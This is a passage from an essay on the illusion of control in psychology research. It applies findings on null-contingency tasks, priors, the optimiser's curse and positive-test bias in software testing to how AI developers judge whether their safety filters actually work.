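The team can truthfully report 36 patched builds without an incident. If it had patched only 10 builds and left 40 alone, Δp would still have been zero, but the team would have had only 9 such builds to report.

The table doesn't show whether the patch works. Nine clean builds out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, so the patch might help a good deal or do some harm. The comparison also assumes that the two sets of builds are otherwise alike. If the team patched the builds that worried it most, an equal rate of incidents would suggest that the patch works. In the laboratory, the experimenter fixes the outcomes in advance and so knows that the action is useless. The team knows much less, and after 36 successes it can easily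 overlook this.

A very simple learning process is enough to produce the same mistake. Matute and colleagues simulated the four 80% and 20% conditions with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals and people learn associations. The model keeps one number for how strongly the action predicts success and another for the background, meaning everything that is present whether or not one acts. After each trial, it adjusts the numbers for whatever was present:

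change = learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers for whatever was present. With the learning rates in the simulation (0.24 for the action and 0.08 for the background, after a success or a failure), three successful trials would go like this:

1. The person acts and succeeds. The model had predicted 0, so the action rises to 0.24 and the background to 0.08.
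2. The person acts and succeeds again. The prediction was 0.32, which leaves an error of 0.68. The action rises to 0.40 and the background to 0.13.
3. The person does nothing and succeeds anyway. Only the background was present, so only the background rises, to 0.20. The action stays at 0.40.

Trials like the third eventually correct the error. Once the background predicts most of the successes by itself, the two numbers together predict too much whenever the person acts, so the action's number falls back towards zero. But someone who acts 80% of the time rarely sees a trial like the third. In the simulation, the false association took longest to fade when action and success were both frequent, and in people it was still there after 100 trials.

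Belief and use can also reinforce each other. In another experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, some participants gave a useless drug that always caused side effects, and others gave a useless drug that caused none. The second group used the drug more often and believed more strongly that it worked. The title of *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* suggests that a prior belief can start the same cycle. An AI safeguard that is cheap and fast and doesn't annoy users is likely to run all the time, so the staff who rely on it will rarely see what happens without it.

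### Are depressed people more accurate?

Alloy and Abramson's experiments became famous for finding that mildly depressed students were better than the others at noticing that the button did not control the light. Psychologists named this effect depressive realism, and the public came to know it as the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser". If that were right, an illusion of control would seem to be a side effect of ordinary cheerfulness.

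The idea has held up poorly. Moore and Fresco (2012), in *Depressive realism*, pooled 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an overall effect of 0.07 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Both groups were too positive, depressed people by 0.14 standard deviations and the others by 0.29. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tested the claim on 246 online workers and 134 students, using a preregistered plan, and could not reproduce it.

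A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust findings, and that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. The second point has some support. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, Msetfi and colleagues found the original pattern only when the light came on often and the gaps between trials were long.

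The gaps matter because nobody presses the button during them and the light stays off. Suppose a student presses on 20 trials and doesn't press on another 20, and the light comes on 15 times in each case, so Δp is zero. If she also counts 20 gaps as trials without a press, the rate without pressing falls to 15 out of 40, and Δp becomes 0.75 − 0.375, or 0.375. Counted this way, the cheerful students were right to claim some control, and the depressed students had ignored part of the evidence.

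Depressed people sometimes claim less control than others do, and much of that difference may come from how often they act. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012), in *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, asked 49 psychology students to make a flash reappear by pressing the space bar. The flash came back quickly on 38 of 50 trials whatever they did. Students with more symptoms of depression claimed somewhat less control, though the correlation fell just short of statistical significance (−0.27, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They also pressed much less often (−0.52). After the researchers allowed for how often each student pressed, symptoms were almost unrelated to claims of control (−0.06). In a second study with 198 people, instructions influenced how often participants pressed, and symptoms no longer predicted their ratings of control.

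This suggests that putting more pessimistic people in charge of safety judgments would not help AI labs much, because a pessimist who runs the patch on every build learns no more about it than an optimist does.

### Watching someone else act

If the illusion protects people's self-esteem, it should be stronger in those who act than in those who watch, and an early experiment found that it was. But Matute and colleagues point out that the experiment's report does not include how often participants acted, so those who were personally involved may have acted more and therefore seen more coincidences between their actions and the outcome.

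Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013) separated the two explanations with a yoked design, in which each active participant treated fictitious patients while an observer saw the same sequence of treatments and recoveries. In their first experiment, active participants and observers believed to a similar degree that the useless drug worked.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried harder to make the active participants care. Each knew that a partner in the next cubicle was following every decision on a copy of the screen. There were 100 patients, 80% of whom would recover with or without the drug. Half of the active participants had enough of the drug for 7 in every 10 patients, and the other half had enough for 3 in every 10. People who gave the drug often, or saw someone else give it often, believed more strongly that it worked. Whether they gave it themselves or watched someone else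 do so made much less difference.

This changes the effect one should expect from involvement, which Langer had studied with lottery tickets. People who are deeply involved in a project act more, and that alone gives them more misleading evidence. Matute and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out a separate effect of involvement.

Matute and colleagues advise people who are personally involved to let more neutral observers help them judge, but their own results give little reason to think this is enough. Observers with nothing at stake made the same mistake because they had seen the same evidence. If a team shows an outside reviewer 36 clean builds with the patch and mentions the 14 without it only in passing, or not at all, the reviewer may well share the team's confidence. Her independence would keep the team's pride or deadline from swaying her, but she would also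 need to see the builds without the patch.

### Early successes

The order of successes can matter as well as their number. In an experiment by Langer and Roth, published in 1975, people guessed the results of 30 coin tosses. The experimenters had fixed the outcomes so that everyone was right exactly 15 times. People who had most of their successes early rated their ability to predict the coin more highly than those whose successes came late or were evenly spread.

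Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the experiment online with 289 people and the same sequences. The early-success group got seven of the first eight tosses right and the late-success group got two. The table shows how much higher the early group's answers were than the late group's.

| Question | Early group minus late group |
|---|---|
| How good are you at predicting outcomes like these? (0–100) | +6.0 |
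| How well would you do if distracted? (0–100) | +8.1 |
| How much would you improve with practice? (0–100) | −0.3 |
| How many of the 30 did you get right? | +1.5 |
| How many of the next 100 would you get right? | +5.7 |

Only the difference in remembered successes met the strict significance threshold that the researchers had set beforehand. The largest difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, less than half the 0.89 that Stefan and David had reported in their meta-analysis of experiments of this kind. Eben and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to believe they can predict a toss by watching the coin in the air when it is real than when it is a computer animation. In a companion experiment, the same team again found higher estimates after early wins, though FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance* lists the experiment's overall result as mixed.

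So the effect on these questions is probably real but modest. It is less clear whether it is an illusion of control. Ejova and colleagues object that Langer and Roth never asked people how much control they had, the same objection Presson made to Langer's other studies. A person who remembers 17 correct guesses when there were 15 has a faulty memory, but may draw a sensible conclusion from what they remember.

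Ejova and colleagues asked about control directly, using a football game that worked like a slot machine. The 334 participants chose a player and a direction for each kick, but the game fixed in advance which 8 of the 48 kicks would score. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I got better with practice" as reasons for their goals. People whose goals came late claimed more control through skill than people whose goals came early, which is the reverse of the coin-toss result. The late scorers may have felt that they were learning, or the early scorers may have noticed that nothing they tried was working any more. The early group tended to remember more goals, but the difference wasn't reliable. The result on control isn't strong evidence either, because the printed test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12, not the 0.03 printed beside it. One of the two must be a misprint.

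Four earlier experiments had found a stronger effect from early successes, and one had found a stronger effect from late ones. A good first month with a new safeguard might lead an AI team to remember it as having worked better than it did. A run of improving results might do more to persuade the team that its own adjustments caused the improvement. There is little evidence yet for either prediction.

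### Chance correlations without an inflated view of oneself

The usual explanation of the illusion is that people overestimate their own powers. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) tested whether it could instead arise because people are good at detecting links between their actions and outcomes, including links that occur by chance.

The 48 participants wore glasses that blocked the view of their hands. On each of 300 trials, they moved a hand in an anticlockwise circle over a motion tracker while watching a dot on a screen. The dot followed the participant's hand on half of the trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial on the other half. Participants knew that the two kinds of trial were equally common. After each trial, they answered whether they had controlled the dot.

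Participants claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of those where they did not. Overall, they claimed control on about 62% of trials but had it on 50%. By the usual standard, this is a considerable illusion of control.

But the replayed movements were not all alike. Some happened to match the participant's hand closely, and others did not. For every trial, the researchers calculated the correlation between the path of the hand and the path of the dot, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted a curve to each participant's answers in which the odds of claiming control depended on

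β₀ + β₁ × correlation.

A positive β₁ means that a closer match makes a "yes" more likely, while β₀ measures the tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the match. If people claimed control regardless of the evidence, β₀ should have been positive. On average, β₁ was 19.6 and β₀ was −17.8. At those values, "yes" becomes more likely than "no" above a correlation of about 0.91, so participants needed a close match before they claimed control. The researchers warn against reading much into the negative β₀, because everyone was drawing similar circles, so even the replays usually matched to some degree, and people expected to answer "no" on many trials.

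They therefore tested the idea in two further ways. First, they used each participant's curve to simulate answers for random pairs of hand and dot movements. The simulated answers were also biased towards claiming control, but much less than the real ones (−0.22 compared with −0.71, where zero means no bias).

The second test treated each answer as a process in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for "yes" or "no". In one version, the sensitive agent, the chance correlation on each trial determined how the evidence built up. The other version, the grandiose agent, also allowed the process to start closer to "yes". The sensitive version accounted for 66.5% of the variation between participants in how far they leaned towards claiming control. Adding predictions from the grandiose version raised this to 66.9%, which was not a reliable improvement.

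The model's success is partly unsurprising, because the researchers had fitted it to the same participants' answers. The finding that the head start added nothing is more informative. The experiment shows that an illusion of control can arise in people without an exaggerated view of themselves. It does not show that every such illusion arises this way, and Yon and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They mention Langer's card players, who became confident before seeing any outcome and so could not have been relying on chance correlations in the game.

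The harm from such sensitivity depends on how often people really are in control. In this experiment, participants who claimed control were right 71% of the time. If the dot had followed the hand on only 10% of trials and people had answered in the same way, those who claimed control would have been right 21% of the time.

Safety teams are in a similar position when they make many small changes and watch a measure that varies by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that do nothing, and credits a change whenever the measure then improves by an amount that luck alone would produce one time in 20. The team has a 64% chance of crediting at least one change. This can happen even if the engineers are modest and attentive, so telling them to be humbler would not fix the problem.

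### How far safety work resembles these tasks

Once a company has released an AI model, its staff see much the same pattern of evidence as the people who gave Batatrim to most of their patients. Nearly all conversations end harmlessly, whatever safeguards are in place, and the safeguards run almost all the time because few people would want to be responsible for switching them off. Most of what the staff see therefore falls into cell a, and cells c and d are close to empty. For example, someone who says "The filter has been on for a year and nothing has gone wrong" is describing only cell a.

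Before release, a developer can send the same thousand dangerous requests to a model with a filter on and again with it off, and calculate Δp for those requests. Participants in the Batatrim task could not make this comparison, because they either treated a patient or did not, and never learned what would have happened otherwise. The developer can also keep logs, while the participants had to rely on memory, and she may understand the filter well enough to have reasons for trusting it that do not depend on coincidences. It would be odd for her to judge such a filter the way the students judged the light.

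Other precautions are harder to switch off for a test. A lab cannot easily train the same staff twice, or release the same model with and without a review meeting. If the illusion occurs in safety work, it is most likely to involve these precautions, or safeguards that nobody has tested since the model was released.

A company can test a safeguard after release by comparing conversations with and without it, but this takes many conversations. Suppose a filter halves the rate of dangerous answers from 2 to 1 in every 10,000 conversations. A company would need roughly 235,000 conversations with the filter and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large company has enough users, but it would have to leave many of them without the filter's protection.

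Feedback in safety work is also slower and less complete than in the experiments. Participants learned the result of each decision within seconds, and they saw every failure. An AI developer may hear of a harmful use months later or never, and until then the failure counts as a success. If 30% of the team's builds had caused incidents but its monitoring caught only a third of them, the team would still have recorded 90% of builds as clean. Apparent success, whose frequency is one of the two things that drive the illusion, would be so common partly because monitoring was weak.

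All of this makes it hard to tell whether a particular team has the illusion. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* explains that researchers can diagnose illusory control only when they know how much control a person really has, which they almost never know outside the laboratory. Experiments with a useless drug also don't show how often people overestimate a real effect, as when a developer thinks a filter stops 90% of attacks but it stops 60%.

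## Partial control and other explanations of the same error

In a null-contingency task, people rate a button that has no effect. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, they can only overrate the button, whereas a developer can overrate or underrate a filter that partly works. Suppose people are unsure of the button's effect, and their private guesses range evenly from −20 to +20 points, with a correct average of zero. The half with negative guesses would answer 0 and the other half would average 10, so the group would average 5. An experimenter would report an illusion of control, even though the private guesses were unbiased on average.

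Total control has the opposite problem, since people who misjudge it can only underestimate it. AI developers have partial control over most of what they do, so experiments in which people have partial control are more relevant to them.

### Weak control and strong control

Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, ran three studies in which some participants had a good deal of control. In one task, people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. Clicking worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time, according to *the illusion of the illusion of control*, which relies on a book by Phil Rosenzweig. People overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%. Gino and colleagues concluded that overestimation had looked universal because earlier researchers had mostly studied situations with little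 control.

If that is right, we can't infer from the classic experiments that developers overrate their safeguards. Developers with strong safeguards would tend to underrate them.

But there is a problem with the data. Don Moore, who also wrote the overconfidence paper with Healy, said in April 2024 that Gino handled all the data files. His statement is in Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, a page that records who handled the data for each study. Moore never had the raw data and was not sure whether the data needed to reproduce the results were available.

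This matters because Harvard Business School concluded after an 18-month investigation that Gino had committed academic misconduct in other work, as The Harvard Crimson reported. The university revoked her tenure in 2025. *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) compares the original and posted versions of data from a 2020 paper and describes the alterations that produced its published result. Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against Harvard (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked him to reconsider the breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

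Misconduct in other studies does not show that the data on control are false. Moore also reports that a preregistered replication of Study 2 "largely" reproduced the original results, but he gives no figures, so it is unclear how much smaller or less consistent the effect was the second time. By contrast, *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* repeated a different Gino experiment, on how luck affects ethical judgments, and did not confirm the original result in its main preregistered test. The replication Moore reports is better evidence than the 2011 paper. Alloy and Abramson had already found the same general pattern in 1979, with people overestimating low control and underestimating high control.

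### Regression towards a prior

People could produce this pattern without any particular wish to feel in control. They may begin with a rough expectation of how much control they have, called a prior, and not move far enough from it when they see evidence:

estimate = w × truth + (1 − w) × prior

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to the evidence. When w is one half, the estimate is halfway between the truth and the prior.

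| True control | Estimate with a prior of 50% | Estimate with a prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 70% | 85% |

The error is (1 − w) × (prior − truth), so people overestimate control when it is below their prior and underestimate it when it is above. Gino and colleagues similarly suggested that judgments combine the observed frequency, some error and prior beliefs. Moore and Healy had earlier based their theory of overconfidence on the idea that people have imperfect information.

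The weight need not stay at one half. If a prior is worth as much as k trials, someone who has seen n trials should use

w = n / (n + k).

If a person's prior counts as much as 20 trials, then after she has seen 20 trials her estimate is halfway between the prior and the truth. After 180 trials, w is 0.9, so with a prior of 50% she judges true control of 10% to be 14%. A team's prior should hardly affect its judgment of a filter it has tested on thousands of attacks, as long as the tests resemble real attacks. The prior matters much more for things the team has seldom observed, such as how users respond in the first week after release.

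The simple formula implies that people with total control should underestimate how much they have, but the participants whose clicks always worked did not. Perhaps it is easy to notice that a click never fails.

### A test with simulated share prices

Czupryna, Kubińska and Markiewicz (2018), in *Can Conjugate Prior Probability Explain the Illusion of Control?*, tested partial control without Gino's involvement. They asked 51 finance students in Kraków to try to steer a simulated share price upward by holding the cursor over a yellow circle. Each of the nine rounds had 50 steps. In some rounds steering raised the chance of a price rise, in others it lowered the chance, and in the rest it had no effect. The researchers had warned the students that steering might have no effect. After each round, students estimated the chance of a rise with and without steering, and the difference between the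 two estimates was their perceived control.

| Real control | Average control in the outcomes students saw | Average perceived control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (three rounds) | +0.03, −0.02, +0.04 | −0.04, −0.05, −0.04 |
| +0.20 (two rounds) | +0.22, +0.19 | +0.07, +0.18 |
| +0.40 (one round) | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| −0.20 (one round) | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| −0.40 (two rounds) | −0.40, −0.42 | −0.25, −0.22 |

Students clearly underestimated their control when it was strong, whether it helped or hurt them, but they did not overestimate it when they had none. Czupryna and colleagues suggest that training in finance and frequent feedback protected them from overestimating it.

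A simpler possibility is that the students had a prior about each rate instead of about their control. Czupryna and colleagues found that estimates of the chance of a rise tended towards 50%. In the round with real control of +0.40, the price went up in 66% of the steps that students steered and 24% of the others. The students' average estimates, including one student whom the table leaves out, were 52% and 41%.

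If people move each rate halfway to 50%, rates of 90% and 50% become 70% and 50%, so a difference of 40 points shrinks to 20. Two rates of 90% both become 70%, so the difference stays at zero. This kind of regression makes people underrate real effects but never see an effect where there is none. They would overestimate zero control only if they also had a prior that their actions help.

The way a lab asks the question could therefore affect the answer. Staff might underrate a filter if they separately estimate how often attacks succeed with it on and off, but may rely more on their general belief that filters help if they are asked "How much does the filter help?" One experiment with 51 students is weak evidence for this, and the students' estimates did not all follow the same pattern. A group of 12 overestimated their control by 0.11 when they had none and underestimated it by 0.10 when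 it was strong, although the researchers identified this group by sorting the students' answers afterwards.

### Could a high prior be reasonable?

In *The illusion of control: A Bayesian perspective*, Harris and Osman (2012) argue that the illusion can be a by-product of sound reasoning. People can reasonably use past experience to judge how likely they are to control an outcome, and in most situations where they can practise and choose, their actions do make a difference.

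Suppose this is true of eight such situations in ten. Someone facing a new one should start with an 80% probability that she has some control (odds of 4 to 1). If the first results are twice as likely without control as with it, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still gives a 67% probability of control. If a psychologist has disconnected the button, her estimate will be too high. Her probabilities may be well calibrated across all the situations she meets, but the psychologist sees only the cases where the button does nothing.

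On this view, skill cues are evidence of control, and they mislead people only in unusual places such as laboratories and casinos. But a sufficiently high prior can explain almost any overestimate afterwards, so the account is persuasive only if someone measures the prior separately. It also fits the experiments on choice poorly, because choosing made no reliable difference even when Klusowski and colleagues withheld the odds and participants had to rely on their own expectations.

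Harris and Osman's second argument is that, in many important situations, people lose more by underestimating their chance of control than by overestimating it, because they give up on something they could have changed. Moore's blog post *Illusions of Control* mentions an experiment in which obese people who read about the American Medical Association's decision to classify obesity as a disease became less inclined to diet.

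This may justify acting on a small chance of control, but not believing that the chance is large. The same post describes people who press an elevator's "close door" button, which, according to the post, building managers have usually disconnected. If pressing it takes a moment and could save several seconds, it is worth doing even for someone who thinks the button probably does nothing. Likewise, a lab can sensibly run a filter that takes few resources and has a 10% chance of helping, but it would be wrong to count the filter as working protection when deciding whether to release a model.

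### Errors that cost less

Gossner and Steiner (2018) go further in *On the Cost of Misperception*, arguing that the false belief itself can be useful. They model a person who is either a "high type", whose choices greatly affect her own welfare, or a "low type", whose choices affect it less.

1. She forms a correct probability p that she is the high type.
2. She memorises a value m, which can differ from p.
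3. Later she recalls q, which is m plus random noise.
4. She then learns what her options would pay each type, and takes the one that looks best given q.

A recall error costs her nothing unless it changes her choice. When she has little control, her options are worth nearly the same, so a small error can easily change which one looks best. When she has a lot of control, the options are usually further apart and the same error seldom matters. The average loss from acting on q when the truth is p is

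L(p, q) = ∫ v″(s)(s − p) ds, taken from s = p to s = q.

In this formula, v(s) is the payoff she can expect if her belief s is correct. Its second derivative, v″(s), is large where near-ties between options are common and the loss from choosing wrongly grows quickly. Under Gossner and Steiner's assumptions, v″ falls as s rises, so overestimates reduce her payoff less than underestimates of the same size.

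For example, suppose each payoff has two equally variable parts, and one of them counts three times as much for the high type as for the low type. If the true probability is 50%, the average loss from recalling 40% is about 38% larger than the average loss from recalling 60%. Since she can't prevent the noise, she does best to memorise a number somewhat above 50%.

The model implies an upward bias at nearly every level of p, including high ones, whereas regression towards a prior implies a downward bias at high levels. The students in Kraków and the people whose clicks worked 85% of the time both gave estimates that were too low. This is evidence against the model as a general explanation, but it is not decisive, because p is the probability that a person is a high-control type, not the amount of control the person has.

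The model is also a poor defence of optimism at a lab. It minimises a person's own losses across the decisions she typically meets. Releasing a dangerous AI system is not a typical decision, and much of the loss would fall on people outside the company, so a bias that served a developer well in everyday life could still be harmful when she decides on a release.

### The optimiser's curse

A lab can also overrate a safeguard even when every estimate is unbiased and nobody overestimates their own influence. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, because that estimate is probably high partly by luck.

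Suppose a lab has ten safeguards that each block exactly 90% of attacks, and tests each on a separate set of 100 prompts. Each safeguard will score 90% on average, but the highest of the ten scores will average about 94.3%. The top-scoring safeguard will therefore seem, on average, to miss fewer than 6 attacks in 100, when its true rate is 10 in 100.

A pass mark does not solve the problem. If the lab requires a score of 94%, a single safeguard has about a 12% chance of passing by luck, but there is about a 71% chance that at least one of the ten will pass.

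The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more. If one safeguard blocks 99% of attacks and the other nine block 80%, the best one will almost always win, and its average score will be close to its true value. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrected some simulation results in the original paper but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. Ten variants of one filter, made by the same team, are likely to have similar true values, so the curse is likely to be strong.

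One remedy is to pull every score towards the group average, as in hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler took this approach. In the example, the best adjustment would bring all ten scores back to about 90%. So regression towards a prior, which looks like a mistake in the laboratory, is correct here if the prior comes from how similar safeguards actually performed. Retesting the top scorer on fresh prompts would also work.

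If a lab's chosen safeguard performs worse in use than in testing, the lab can't conclude from the drop alone that the safeguard's builders had an illusion of control, because the curse could also explain it.

### When to expect overconfidence

The experiments on partial control suggest that developers will be overconfident when their prior overstates their control and they have too little evidence to correct it. Both conditions could easily hold after release. Developers spend most of their time on problems where changing the code or the training has a visible effect, and they may expect the same of the behaviour of strangers, which they influence much less. But this is a conjecture about developers' priors, and experiments with buttons and lights can't settle it.

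A lab could test it by asking developers to write down, before any testing, how much each of several dozen planned safeguards will reduce successful attacks. They would estimate again after the usual tests. A separate team would then measure the true reduction with much larger tests and with attackers free to change their methods. The comparison should include the safeguards that the lab rejected, because otherwise the optimiser's curse could account for the whole result. It should also include equally informed colleagues who built none of the safeguards, to separate the effect of involvement from that of a shared prior.

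Suppose the developers' first estimates averaged 80%, the measured reduction averaged 50%, and their estimates after testing averaged 65%. The developers would have moved halfway from their first estimates to the measured reduction and would still be overconfident by 15 points. If the measured reduction averaged 90% instead, moving halfway would leave them at 85%, which is 5 points too low, and a warning against overconfidence would make their estimates worse.

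## Studies of traders, drivers and software testers

People may overrate their control because they start out expecting to have a lot of it and then see too little evidence. If so, years of practice should correct the error, provided the practice supplies useful evidence. Traders, drivers and software testers have real skill but only partial control over results, so they resemble AI developers more closely than a student pressing a disconnected button does.

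### Traders in London

Traders compete with each other, choose their own positions and work with familiar tools, while much price movement is random. In *Trading on illusions* (2003), Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues gave 107 traders a computer task to measure the illusion of control. According to Foulke (2014), in a blog post for the investment firm Alpha Architect, the traders worked at four investment banks in London, and 55 were managers of some kind.

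*Illusion of Control* (De Palma, 2007), which reposts a Bloomberg column, describes a study in which traders watched a line on a chart start at zero and move up or down every half-second for 50 seconds. The researchers told them that pressing Z, X or C might affect the line, and afterwards asked how much influence they had had. The keys had no effect. Some traders realised this, but others were convinced that they had been in full control.

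Traders who claimed more control earned less, and their managers rated their performance lower, but accounts differ on which ratings were lower. The column quotes the researchers as finding a link with pay and with contribution to the desk's profits, but not with risk management, analytical ability or people skills. Wilkin's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Illusions of Control*, also reports the link with pay and profits, but adds that traders with a stronger illusion did worse on risk management and analytical ability. The two accounts may describe different analyses, for instance before and after allowing for experience. Risk management, one of the disputed ratings, is the one that most resembles a safety judgment.

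Even a real link could be weak. With 107 people, a correlation of only about 0.19 is statistically significant. At that strength, the illusion would account for about 4% of the variation in pay, which is too little for a bank to identify its bad traders by testing for the illusion.

The correlation also doesn't show that the illusion caused the poor results. Traders who overrated their control could have taken random price movements as proof that a failing strategy worked, and stuck with it. In *Technical Analysis Gives You Courage, but Not Money*, Kubińska, Czupryna and colleagues propose another explanation, that overconfident traders may rely more on technical analysis. This is the practice of predicting prices from patterns in past prices, and the evidence for it is contradictory.

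But poor results could also cause the illusion. Wilkin describes an experiment by Friedland and colleagues in which people under high stress showed a stronger illusion of control, and traders who are losing money are probably under more stress than those making it. Something else could also cause both the illusion and the poor results. The Open University's research summary, *Improved decision-making for traders and private investors in financial markets*, attributes the illusion to the avoidance of negative emotion, which might also lead a trader to put off closing a losing position.

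The sample also excludes traders the banks had already dismissed. If traders with a strong illusion of control tended to lose a lot of money and leave, the link between the illusion and poor performance would be stronger among all traders than among those who remained.

Measuring the illusion in new recruits and following their careers would at least show which came first. Wilkin analysed data from 60 trainee traders in London who had finished four months of training, but could not follow them into their jobs. The trainees spent ten trials trying to control a green light that did not depend on their actions, and on average claimed 29.5 points of control out of 100. Students in an earlier experiment had claimed 27.4, which was not reliably different. With so few trials, the light could have matched a trainee's presses by chance, so some of the claims may have been reasonable. Trainees who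 described themselves as more impulsive tended to be more prone to the illusion (a correlation of 0.29), and impulsiveness is another trait that could hurt a trader's results by itself.

### Drivers and passengers

The traders' task could not show whether people who claimed control were just optimistic in general. In 1993, the British psychologist Frank McKenna found a way to separate the illusion of control from general optimism. He asked people how likely they were to be in a road accident compared with other drivers, either when driving or when travelling as a passenger. They answered on a scale from −5 (much less likely) to +5 (much more likely). Foulke reports that 99 university staff and students took part. The average answer was −1.41 for driving and 0.01 for being a passenger.

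People felt safer than average when they were driving, but not when someone else was. If they had believed that accidents generally happen to others, they should have felt safer than average as passengers too. McKenna concluded that the basic mechanism was an illusion of control rather than a general optimism bias.

It is less clear how much of the drivers' confidence was mistaken. If 10 drivers in every 100 cause half of all accidents, the other 90 each have only about 56% of the average risk and would be right to call themselves safer than average. McKenna's result shows that control affects how safe people feel, but measuring how far they were wrong would require accident records.

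Harris and Middleton challenged McKenna's conclusion a year later. Doğan (2006) describes their study in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors*. People rated their own risk of various misfortunes lowest, followed by the risk to an acquaintance, a friend's friend and a typical student. Their ratings of how much control each person had did not follow the same pattern. So control cannot explain all optimism about risk, but this doesn't refute McKenna's finding, because people may have more than one reason for feeling safe.

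Feeling in control may also affect how people drive. Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed people video simulations and asked some to imagine driving and others to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving tolerated higher speeds. The two groups did not differ reliably in how closely they would follow another car, which gaps they would pull into or when they would overtake. One positive result out of four is modest evidence, since four independent tests of nonexistent effects would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

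Doğan found the same difference between driver and passenger among 307 Turkish drivers. Those with a stronger illusion of control had been in more accidents, especially ones in which they played an active part. This fits the idea that the illusion leads to risk-taking, but the amount people drive could explain part of the link, since someone who drives every day has more chances to crash and may also feel more at ease behind the wheel.

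Driving experience does not seem to reduce the illusion. DeJoy (1989), in *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception*, found that optimism increased with driving experience and was stronger for accidents that drivers thought they could control. Young and novice drivers were more realistic in Doğan's sample. *Self-bias in older drivers' judgments of accident likelihood* (1993) reports no effect of years of experience. Some increase in confidence is justified, since people get better at driving, but none of these studies found that experience reduced confidence.

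### Tests that confirm the program works

Software testing is the closest older parallel to developers checking their own safeguards, because testers also choose what evidence they see. If an online form should accept ages from 18 to 65, a tester who enters 25, 40 and 60 is running positive tests, which check whether the form works as intended. Entering 17, 66, −4 or the word "forty" is more likely to expose a fault.

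In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994), Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues ran two experiments on how people with different amounts of expertise tested software. They found substantial evidence that participants preferred positive tests. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005), a review, reports about four positive tests for every one that challenges the program.

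The harm done by that ratio depends on where the faults are. If each positive test has a 1% chance of revealing a fault and each challenging test has a 5% chance, a tester who runs 80 positive and 20 challenging tests will miss the fault about 16% of the time. Reversing the numbers reduces this to about 1%. If both kinds of test were equally likely to reveal the fault, the ratio would not matter. It also makes sense to check that a program can do its main job before trying to break it. But a safeguard's main job is to withstand people trying to get round it. Its builders can easily run hundreds of tests with the sort of request they designed it to catch and learn very little about the requests it will miss.

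A preference for positive tests produces a long run of successes, and the experiments with buttons and medicines suggest that frequent success makes people credit their own actions. The preference is not itself an illusion of control, since a tester can choose easy tests without having any view of her own influence.

In experiments by Teasley and colleagues, more expert testers relied somewhat less on positive tests. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994) also examined the completeness of the specification, the document that sets out what a program should do. When a specification lists the invalid inputs, a tester can take challenging tests almost directly from it. Safety teams rarely have a specification that complete, because nobody can list every dangerous request in advance, so they have to think of the hard cases themselves.

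Practice does not reliably teach people which methods work, either. *Study Finds Developers Misjudge Which Testing Techniques Actually Work* reports that half the participants were wrong about which of three testing techniques had been most effective for them, and estimates that this mistake could reduce effectiveness by 25 to 31 percentage points. Random guesses would be wrong two-thirds of the time, so the participants had learned only a little. They showed no general bias towards any one technique.

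It is harder to say whether people test their own code less critically than other people's. Margheim, in *How to combat bias in software testing*, a post on a testing company's website, argues that developers easily write tests that follow their own code too closely. This is plausible, but it is an opinion based on experience, and Margheim gives no data. A fair comparison would have pairs of programmers write the same program separately and then test both versions, so that each programmer's tests of her own code could be compared with her tests of her colleague's.

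Authorship probably does not cause the preference for positive tests. The 1994 analysis compared programs that contained errors with programs that did not, which suggests that the researchers supplied the programs and the testers had no work of their own to defend. Testing one's own code does add a risk of making the same mistake twice. A programmer who wrongly thinks that the form should reject people aged exactly 65 will write code that rejects them and a test that expects it to. A colleague who reads the specification correctly would catch this, but might still run four easy tests for every hard one, so having someone else test a safeguard solves only part of the problem.

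### When experts judge well

Some experts are very well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often things happen. Weather forecasters are the standard example. In the 1970s, the meteorologist Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined American forecasts of the chance of rain. It rained on close to 30% of the occasions when forecasters had said 30%, and the match was similarly good at most other probabilities.

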